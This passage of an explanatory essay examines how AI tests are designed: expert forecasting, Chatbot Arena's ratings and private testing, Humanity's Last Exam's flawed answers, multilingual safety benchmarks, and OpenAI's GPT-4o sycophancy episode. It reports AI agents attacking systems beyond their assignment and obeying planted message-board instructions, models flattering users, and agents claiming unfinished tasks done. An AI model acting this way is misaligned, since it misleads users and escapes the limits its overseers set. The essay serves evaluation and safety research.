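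Even on factual questions, the obvious experts may not be the best people to ask. Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) what share of each trial group would complete the core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

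| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, and the biosecurity experts came in between. The virologists overestimated how well the novices would do even without AI, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it once was. This could also affect the questions they write for a test. These findings are tentative because there were only 17 virologists and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

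Parry and colleagues also scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial. The 15 most accurate respondents were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. Before they learned the results, these 15 put the chance of a large outbreak caused by humans in 2028 at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all respondents. Giving more weight to accurate forecasters would therefore have made biology look somewhat less urgent. But one trial is weak evidence for choosing experts, and forecasting skill doesn't qualify someone to write questions about growing viruses. It makes more sense to have virologists write the tasks and to include people with good forecasting records when deciding how much weight those tasks deserve.

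### When experts disagree about harm

Experts can eventually agree on the correct answer to most virology questions, but they may find it harder to agree on which answers are harmful. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, a Carnegie Mellon University study, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who develop safety benchmarks. One, who worked on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. His team held long group discussions and several rounds of labelling to bring the experts closer to agreement.

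Some interviewees saw such disagreement as an obstacle to a valid test. Another thought a benchmark should include the full range of views, because a stereotype that offends people in one part of the world may mean little in another. Li and colleagues cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks, which found that developers often excluded borderline cases that labellers disagreed about. Such a benchmark covers the harms everyone recognises but omits the disputed ones, where a developer might most need guidance.

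Five interviews can't show how common either view is. The researchers found their participants through professional contacts and social media, and none of the five focused on dangerous biology, where a similar choice arises. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark has 542 requests and a policy on which ones a model serving the general public should refuse. Of the 542, 149 concern legitimate research that someone could exploit. Beam refused 67.3% of those 149, and each refusal raised its score. A scientist who needed that information for a vaccine would count the same refusals as failures. The experts who wrote the policy had to weigh the scientist's loss against the risk of misuse, which is a judgement about values as well as biology.

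### Keeping the content secret

As with cyber tests, publishing a biology test could help attackers and make later scores unreliable. An interviewee told Li and colleagues that a prompt is valid only until its author shares it. Human participants can also cheat. Zhang and colleagues gave their benchmarks code names and made participants agree not to share the questions. A few still found exact questions from two public benchmarks online, and the researchers stopped collecting data early on one of them, Humanity's Last Exam.

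Secrecy means that outsiders have to trust whoever decides what to publish. For the laboratory trial, an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the risks and authorised publication. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body, helped to fund the trial and had a representative on the board. The funders had no authority over the design, the researchers registered their plans before they knew the results, and nothing suggests that the industry influenced the findings.

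Safety concerns can also change what a test measures. Specialists drew up 14 criteria for judging the plans in Reflection AI's trial, but left out several key ones so that the scoring guide could not help an attacker. A participant who solved a step covered by an omitted criterion would have got no credit for it. The specialists had a good reason for the omissions, but readers cannot tell how much they affected the scores without knowing which steps are missing.

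## The crowd chooses: Chatbot Arena and Humanity's Last Exam

The virologists who write biology tests are usually invited to do so, but the organisers of two of the best-known AI tests opened the work to a crowd. In Chatbot Arena, anyone can ask a question and judge the answers. For Humanity's Last Exam, nearly a thousand people, most of them researchers or graduates, competed for prizes by submitting questions that leading models could not answer. The crowd supplied the questions for both tests, but the organisers' rules strongly influenced what the tests measure.

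### How votes become a ranking

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023, which has since become a company called Arena. A user types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users had submitted more than 10 million of these comparisons by June 2026.

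Ranking models by the share of votes they win would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain that the operators use the Bradley-Terry model instead, a method that also ranks players in sports and online games. It gives each AI model a positive number for its strength, π, and assumes that model i beats model j with this probability:

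P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A computer then finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. Suppose model A wins two thirds of its votes against B, and B wins two thirds against C. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results, and the formula predicts that A would win four fifths of its votes against C, even if voters had never compared the two.

Arena converts strengths into ratings, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the strength. A model with a 100-point lead is therefore expected to win 64% of the votes, and one with a 20-point lead about 53%. In early September 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, the top ten text models were rated between about 1492 and 1507. At those ratings, the first-place model would be expected to win only about 52% of votes against the tenth-place model.

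### Whatever people happen to ask

Arena's votes cover whatever users type that month, not a list of topics drawn up by its staff, so a topic's weight depends on how much it interests users. Singh and colleagues note that the users lean towards software developers. In one published sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The site also rejected prompts longer than 12,000 characters, which ruled out most work on long documents.

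The mix of prompts changes over time. Non-English prompts rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Chinese prompts reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the operators introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell back to 6.2% by January 2025. Arena later reported that coding questions were becoming more common and creative writing less common.

The rating formula assumes that all comparisons involve the same kind of task, which is no longer true when the mix of tasks changes. A model that stopped competing in 2024 keeps a rating based on the questions of 2024. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had practically stopped appearing, although the operators had listed only 47 as retired. They also simulated four models while the tasks gradually changed, and found that retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking of the four.

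Ordinary users also ask different questions from specialists, even on the same subject. Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, found a clear difference between the health questions that healthcare professionals and the general public ask chatbots, and classified 61.2% of the professionals' questions in their own field as highly difficult. A model could answer the public's health questions well and still be a poor assistant for a doctor.

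The operators edit what the crowd produces. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2025 they strengthened their filter for frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. They also discard conversations in which a user tries to find out a model's name, and votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns. In November 2025 they added a leaderboard for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total. These decisions are sensible, but with each one Arena's staff change how much some users' questions count.

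### Private tests before a public score

Singh and colleagues combined records of 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site. The team complained mainly that developers could test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels, look at the scores, and make only the best version public. They counted 27 private versions from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

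The Llama 4 incident shows how the crowd's choices affect what Chatbot Arena measures. Meta entered an "experimental" version of the model that ranked second. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users soon noticed that the public release lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers of the arena version. The operators, then called LMArena, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". Voters had in effect rewarded a writing style that a company could use in the arena without offering it to customers.

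Private testing can raise a score even when the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer submits 27 such versions, and each rating contains an independent, normally distributed error. On average, the largest of the 27 errors is about two standard errors above zero. If the standard error is 10 points, the best-scoring version will be rated about 20 points too high. In the September 2026 ranking, an extra 20 points would have moved the tenth-place model into first.

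An error of 10 points is realistic for a new model. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before listing a model. With 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error of the share of votes won is about 1.6 percentage points. When models are evenly matched, one rating point corresponds to about 0.14 percentage points, so the standard error of the rating is about 11 points. This error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes.

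Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

### Prompts as training data

A developer whose model appears in the arena can also collect the prompts that users send it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Part of the difference came from how often the site showed each company's models. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of comparisons, whereas the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%.

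To test how much the arena data helped, the researchers trained three versions of a small model that differed only in the share of their training data that came from the arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. An AI model compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training data from the arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
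|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the general knowledge exam, fell slightly. The arena data evidently taught the model to answer the kinds of questions arena users ask, without making it more knowledgeable. Users also repeat questions, which makes past data more useful. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. A company with a large share of last month's questions can therefore prepare for the arena, although the new questions users write every day make this harder than preparing for a fixed exam.

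### The operators' reply, and what they changed

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed most of this. The operators said that any developer could submit as many private versions as the site had room for, that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that they had tested nine private models for Cohere itself in 2025. They said the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the scores were not evidence of a real difference. They also objected that the experiment with training data used an AI judge instead of human votes.

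They were right that the experiment shows a gain on ArenaHard and only suggests one in the arena. The point about overlapping margins is also correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism. The two scores differed by chance, and a developer who is allowed to hide one can publish the higher one.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent gains from their simulations, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena said the simulated gains depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This roughly matches the arithmetic above, since more votes mean a smaller error.

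The operators added that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. If a lucky version starts with 1,000 votes and a rating 20 points too high, another 2,000 votes will reduce the excess to about 7 points. But a company announces its ranking when it releases the model, and most people who read the announcement will have stopped checking the leaderboard by the time the rating settles.

LMArena's best argument was that private testing helps developers find their best model. If one of 27 versions gives people better answers, everyone benefits when the company releases that one. The argument depends on arena voters wanting what other users want, and the reaction to Llama 4 suggests that they sometimes don't.

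Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy dated April 2026, meets some of them.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Arena gives private results only to the developer |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Developers can test several, with no stated limit |
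| Retire proprietary and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models mainly according to how uncertain their scores are | Usually equal chances, with more for new and leading models; the calculation corrects for this |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Since September 2025, Arena has also marked scores based on votes from private testing as "preliminary" until it has enough votes from after the release. Readers can now see that a score may fall, but they still can't find out how many versions the developer tried. Arena still shares conversations from private tests with developers to help them improve their models.

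Arena's business has changed more than its rules. In September 2025 it began selling detailed analyses of its users' votes to AI developers and other companies, and by June 2026 this was bringing in $100 million a year, as Constantin reported. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October, and that Arena said it was taking on the role of a neutral third party. Nothing published shows that a customer has bought a better score. But some of Arena's income comes from the companies it ranks, so it has a reason to avoid rules they would dislike, such as a requirement to publish every private result.

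Arena's staff now decide more of what the site measures. In June 2026 they launched a leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. It draws on votes and on signs of trouble in users' sessions, such as repeated attempts and expressions of disapproval. The Alignment Index, which followed in October, tracks how often agents do things nobody asked for, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or say they have finished a task when they haven't. Users still supply the tasks, but the company defines what counts as a failure. When it changed its definition of reliable use of the command line on 12 October, many models moved up or down the list.

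### An exam that models had to fail

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI gave the crowd a narrower job, asking experts to submit harder exam questions. They needed these because, by late 2024, leading models were scoring around 90% on popular exams such as MMLU, too high to tell the models apart. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries, and 2,500 questions in the final version of Humanity's Last Exam. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question they accepted could also become a co-author of the paper.

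*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes how the organisers chose the questions. When a contributor submitted one, several leading models tried to answer it. A question that needed a short written answer passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Specialists then reviewed these in two rounds. The organisers later removed questions whose answers were easy to find online and, as Scale AI explains, replaced some of them from a reserve.

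Nobody decided in advance how many questions each subject should have in Humanity's Last Exam. Mathematics ended up with 41% of the questions, followed by biology and medicine with 11% and computer science with 10%. Physics had 9%, as did the humanities and social sciences combined. Chemistry had 7%, engineering 4%, and other subjects the remaining 9%.

The rules of Humanity's Last Exam favoured mathematics. Each question needed one indisputable answer that a computer could check, which is easier to arrange for a calculation than for an interpretation of a novel. A mathematician can also invent a problem that appears nowhere online, whereas a historian's facts usually come from a source that a model may have read. The choice of contributors probably mattered too, because the people most likely to respond were academics who already followed AI, had time to test questions against chatbots,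 and cared about a prize or co-authorship of the paper. A nurse or an electrician may know plenty that models get wrong, but the organisers wanted graduate-level questions.

The resulting exam measures how well models answer closed-ended academic questions that the models of late 2024 could not. It gives the most weight to subjects where those models were weakest or where difficult questions were easiest to write, whether or not anyone needs help with those subjects.

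### Wrong answers in the answer key

Every model may fail a question because it is difficult or because its official answer is wrong. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes the filter. If one in twenty of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer, nearly all of those 3,500 would have passed, making up about 27% of the 13,000 questions that went to reviewers. A filter like this makes wrong official answers several times more common than they were among the submissions, and the reviewers have to find them.

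The reviewers did not have to check an author's full reasoning if it would take them more than five minutes. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, examined the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It estimated that published research directly contradicted the official answers to 29% of them, give or take about 4 percentage points. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a handful of atoms of it, and chemists expect it to be a solid.

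The exam's makers ran their own audits and found that experts disagreed with the official answer to about 15% of questions overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Some of those experts may be mistaken, so these are not exact error rates. But even the lower figure matters when the best models score about 75%. A model that knew every true answer might score around 85%, and any score above that would come partly from matching wrong official answers.

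The organisers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*, by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026. Making the exam more reliable gave the organisers more control over its content, since they decided which three fifths of the crowd's questions to leave out.

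When Phan and colleagues published the exam in early 2025, the best score on the full set was 8%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published by Anthropic, reports a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Some of the increase came from tools, which the newer model could use and the older ones could not. The filter also lowered the early scores by keeping only questions that models like the older ones had just failed. But tools and selection cannot explain most of a rise this large. Models have become far better at this kind of question in less than two years, and the exam will soon be too easy to distinguish the best ones, which is the problem it was designed to solve.

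### Tests written by communities

Arena's users and the exam's contributors did not set out to represent anyone, but other projects ask particular communities what a good answer would be. The largest is probably Weval, a free platform from the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in AI. The nonprofit's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* argues that a company in San Francisco cannot test whether AI works in every clinic in Mumbai or classroom in Montana, but the doctors and teachers who work there can.

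A contributor to Weval writes a "blueprint", which contains prompts and a description of what a good answer should include or avoid. A midwife, for example, could write a patient's question about bleeding during pregnancy and require the answer to say when to go to hospital. Weval runs the prompts on many models, scores the answers and repeats the test automatically as models change. Weval's *A Platform to Build and Share AI Evaluations* lists clinical advice, regional knowledge and legal reasoning among the subjects in its public library. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* adds mental health and describes plans to combine the tests into overall leaderboards.

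Weval's library includes tests that neither of the larger crowds would produce. An Arena user with a legal problem in Kenya may not know whether the answer is correct, and the exam's organisers would have rejected the question if any model could answer it. But a combined leaderboard would again require someone to decide how much weight to give a test of Kenyan law relative to one on mental health. The contributors are also volunteers, so the library reflects who has heard of Weval and has time to write for it. They can propose tests for the public site, but the people who run it choose which ones to feature.

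There is no public sign that a developer has delayed or changed a model because of a Weval result. Developers have been more willing to use public input on how a model should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a broadly representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained an experimental model to follow the rules the participants favoured. Researchers, rather than the participants, chose the tests that compared this model with an ordinary one.

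### Everyday use and rare dangers

A crowd's prompts cover everyday use well. Russian's share of Arena prompts grew from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A committee would probably not have predicted that growth, and a fixed test written in 2023 would have given Russian far too little weight. Ordinary use also exposes common faults that planned tests can miss, such as an agent saying it has finished a job it never did, and it exposes them sooner when they affect more people.

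For the same reason, the rating barely reflects rare dangers. In September 2026 the leading model's rating rested on 27,189 votes. If one prompt in 100,000 were a serious attempt to get help with a weapon, there would be about a 76% chance that none of those votes involved such a prompt. A single vote that did would have almost no effect on the rating.

Arena's voting could also push ratings in the wrong direction, because a person who wants help with a crime will presumably vote for a model that gives it over one that refuses. This is less of a problem when the user has nothing to gain from a bad answer. But the votes measure what the person asking wants, and they leave out the people an answer could harm, such as the victims of a cyberattack or a fraud.

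Humanity's Last Exam recruited people who knew enough to write questions about severe dangers, but Reuters reported in September 2024 that its organisers wanted no questions about weapons, because of concern that these would be too dangerous for AI systems to study. This was a reasonable precaution for an open call, since the organisers could not vet a thousand strangers or keep their questions secret. It also means that tests of dangerous biology still depend on small groups of hand-picked specialists.

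## Adding tests after failures: red-teaming and GPT-4o's sycophancy

Arena's voters reward answers that please them, and a company that relies on its own users' approval can run into the same problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. AI researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later added a test for sycophancy. Companies often add tests after failures, but this only works for failures that somebody notices and the company decides to test for.

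### An update that users liked

To train a chatbot, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them, and makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

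Before the release, OpenAI's prepared tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness mostly gave good results. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered harm by malicious users, but also included questions about subjects such as suicide and health. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

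None of OpenAI's launch tests tracked sycophancy, even though the company's Model Spec discouraged it, staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers there were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. The expert testers didn't identify sycophancy as the problem either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against its testers' vague unease. It released the update and later described this as the wrong call. Willison thought its biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over the experts. He is probably right about this case, but a company can't hold back every model that seems odd to a few people. A sycophancy test could have shown whether the testers' unease was justified.

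OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### What OpenAI added to its tests

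OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also promised to treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if it could measure them only roughly. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) included a sycophancy score. On a fixed set of messages resembling real ones, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its successor scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

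These are large improvements, and the trials are especially useful because they come from ordinary use. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward during training, and a model trained this way can learn to avoid the flattery that the scorer recognises while keeping subtler kinds. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, welcomes the reduction in blatant sycophancy as a large short-term improvement but warns that flattery may become more dangerous once users stop noticing it.

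OpenAI then added tests for related harms. In October 2025 it introduced test sets for emotional reliance and mental health, as part of work with more than 170 mental health experts. Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, it also began testing long conversations with simulated users, because some problems appear only after many messages.

OpenAI still publishes results from its tests of emotional reliance, but its recent reports on ChatGPT's default models omit the sycophancy score. Neither OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) nor its *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) has a section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still run the test privately, but readers of these reports can't tell whether the newer models flatter people more than GPT-5 did.

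In August 2026 OpenAI again had to choose between conflicting results. In its simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable answers fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant difference. Trials with users showed no increase in bad answers, so OpenAI released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy. These trials were better evidence than those of April 2025 because this time OpenAI looked for the harm itself as well as for signs that users liked the model.

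Even so, a small trial can miss a rare harm. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports OpenAI's estimates that each week 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In a trial with 10,000 users, that would be about seven and 15 people, too few to affect an average rating much. Among 800 million users, it would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million.

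### Searching a list and lengthening it

A red-teamer can look for new ways to make a model cause a harm already on an evaluation's list, or notice a harm missing from that list. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that people often confuse these two jobs. Several studies have found that automated red-teaming discovers more failures than human red-teaming, faster and at lower cost. In those studies, the benchmark's developers had fixed the list of harms in advance, and searching that list more thoroughly doesn't reveal what is missing from it. The results therefore don't support some readers' conclusion that companies no longer need human testers.

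OpenAI could have repeatedly tested the GPT-4o update for malicious use without learning that the model flattered people who meant no harm. Gaikwad proposes separately measuring how efficiently testers search a given list and how quickly they find new categories of harm. He also wants each benchmark's makers to state which languages, countries and uses it leaves out.

Gaikwad claims, more ambitiously, that the missing harms follow a pattern. The teams that write the standard benchmarks work mostly in English and have American or British law in mind, so they tend to overlook harms that arise elsewhere. He thinks it usually takes someone who knows a place to notice the harms that occur there. Automated auditors, which design their own tests, might weaken this claim if they can find harms that nobody listed for them.

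He draws on precedents from cryptography and medicine. Academic cryptographers spent about two decades judging systems mainly by their mathematics. When Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines in 1993, he found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and human procedures. Researchers from outside the field later discovered whole classes of attack on the hardware. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993, so doctors had much less evidence about how new drugs affected them. Manufacturers also calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. Other researchers had documented the problem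 in 2005, but their findings had not led to a fix, just as knowing about sycophancy had not led OpenAI to change its tests.

These precedents make Gaikwad's argument plausible, but they can't establish that it holds for AI. He names three findings that would count against it:

- an automated attacker that works from an English-centred list finds harms specific to non-Western settings as often as local evaluators do;
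- the harms that English benchmarks miss turn out to be spread randomly across languages and countries;
- incident reports in other languages reach developers, and lead to changes, as quickly as reports in English.

### The same prompts in six languages

Gaikwad ran a small experiment to start testing whether the missed harms follow a pattern. He took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, in English and machine-translated into five other languages. Another small model labelled each answer safe or unsafe. He excluded the 25 requests about copyright because they measured ability instead of safety. For example, the model would reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba.

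The remaining 75 requests included 50 standard ones and 25 "contextual" ones, which come with a background passage.

| Language | Unsafe answers to 50 standard requests | Unsafe answers to 25 contextual requests | Total out of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The model gave 35 unsafe answers to the 375 translated prompts and none to the 75 English ones. If language made no difference and the unsafe answers fell at random among all 450 prompts, the chance that none would be in English would be about 0.13%. This calculation treats every answer as independent, but the translated prompts are the same 75 requests in five languages, which makes the evidence somewhat weaker than it looks.

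The percentages for individual languages are very uncertain. The six unsafe answers to contextual requests in Yoruba give a rate of 24%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.5% to 43.4%, and no Yoruba speaker checked them. Gaikwad checked the translations by comparing two translation systems. When he kept only the prompts on which the two systems broadly agreed, the rate for each language changed by at most 2.4 percentage points. He did not similarly check the labels. He acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effects of bad translation, wrong labels, scarce training data and culture.

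The experiment also didn't add any harms to the list. Gaikwad took requests from an English benchmark and used software to do the translation and labelling. He showed that a suite that tests only in English can miss failures, but once a person had chosen the other languages, software found those failures in about two hours on a consumer computer. To test his claim about local evaluators, he would have needed to include harms that only local people had thought of.

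### Tests that start from local knowledge

The benchmark UbuntuGuard comes closer to testing that claim. It uses questions from a Google project in which 155 specialists from six African countries wrote 8,091 queries intended to expose unsafe answers. The specialists included health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. One query concerned a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks. An American test designer could easily include smoking misinformation in a test without having heard of this belief.

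Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, selected some of the English queries and had GPT-5 write five to eight rules for answering each one. Other AI models then wrote conversations that followed or broke those rules, and Google Translate put both into African languages. The researchers asked 15 models, some of them specialised safety filters and others general-purpose, to identify the conversations that broke the rules. They scored each model using F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

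| Model | All in English | African-language conversations, English rules | All in African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

Of the 15 models, 14 did worse when everything was in an African language than when everything was in English. A company that tested its safety filter only in English would therefore probably overestimate how well it protects people in Ghana or Malawi. But some of the decline may come from faulty translations. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard 120B's score fell by almost 30 points when the researchers translated the rules as well as the conversations.

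Four native speakers each checked 20 translated items in one language. The researchers used their judgements to set a minimum score for translation quality, then removed all items that fell below it in every language. This left 2,307 of the 3,572 translated test items. Nyanja, the language in which models made the most mistakes when everything was translated, kept only 39 of its 144 items, and Tumbuka lost all 261. Machine translation makes it cheaper to test many languages, but the languages it handles badly get the fewest tests, and AI models may be least reliable in those languages.

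Local people also had less control over UbuntuGuard than you might expect from the number of specialists. They chose the subjects, but GPT-5 wrote the rules that defined a safe answer.

Native speakers had more control over *AfriGuard*, a newer benchmark that covers ten African languages with about 1,000 test prompts in each. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) based its ten categories of harm on an existing benchmark, OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, and the work of two specialists in African AI governance, whom they also consulted. An AI model wrote the scenarios and prompts. Three people from the relevant country then judged whether each scenario was realistic, and three native speakers labelled each prompt safe or unsafe. The table shows how safely four models answered, on a scale from 0 to 100.

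| Model | African languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 |

Llama 3.1 8B, which is in the same family and the same size as the model Gaikwad tested, has a very large gap between English and African languages. GPT-5.6 Luna's gap is only about two points, so Gaikwad's result is a poor guide to the strongest current models. Another OpenAI model did the scoring, which may have favoured Luna, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between 96.7 and 32.2.

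Azime and colleagues also found that weaker models often failed to help with dangerous requests only because their answers were garbled. A test that counts every unhelpful answer as a refusal would record these failures as safe behaviour, so a model that had always scored well could become dangerous as its Yoruba improved.

Other outsiders have added tests by trying to make models fail. GSMA, a trade body for mobile operators, supported a competition in which 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attempts, according to its *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*. The organisers kept 4,216 as verified tests. They published the benchmark, which covers eight African languages, in July 2026, according to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*. The competition shows that a shortage of willing testers doesn't explain why many suites omit these languages,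 though developers still have to choose to use the results.

### From an incident to a permanent test

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on difficult cybersecurity exercises. OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI then investigated and asked METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, for a separate analysis limited to the events of 7 to 13 July.

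The incident led to several new tests, which appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In one, testers give a model extremely hard security exercises and check whether it attacks systems outside its assignment. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs, while the newer Astra never did. Another test checks whether an agent follows improper instructions it finds on a message board. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

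OpenAI warns that a score of zero does not prove that Astra will respect every limit, and a test by the AI Security Institute supports this. The institute based the test on recent attacks by AI models on open-source software projects. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra carried out such attacks in 60 of 499 simulated runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, so it might behave differently in reality. But it scored 0% on one test and 12% on another test of similar misbehaviour, which suggests that adding one test per incident is not enough.

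Hugging Face was well placed to report what had happened because it could recognise an attack by an AI agent and the industry paid attention to its account. But someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice in Hausa may never learn that the advice was wrong, and may not know where to report it if they do. Gaikwad points out that databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so developers who rely on them will learn less about harms elsewhere. Developers would not solve this problem by responding faster to the reports they already receive.

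OpenAI now tests its models on conversations that users flagged for factual errors, and for Astra it checks whether the model repeats the error the user reported. User reports are a good source of tests for mistakes that people notice, but they would be a poor way to discover sycophancy, because a person who enjoys being flattered has no reason to complain and may even give the answer a thumbs-up.

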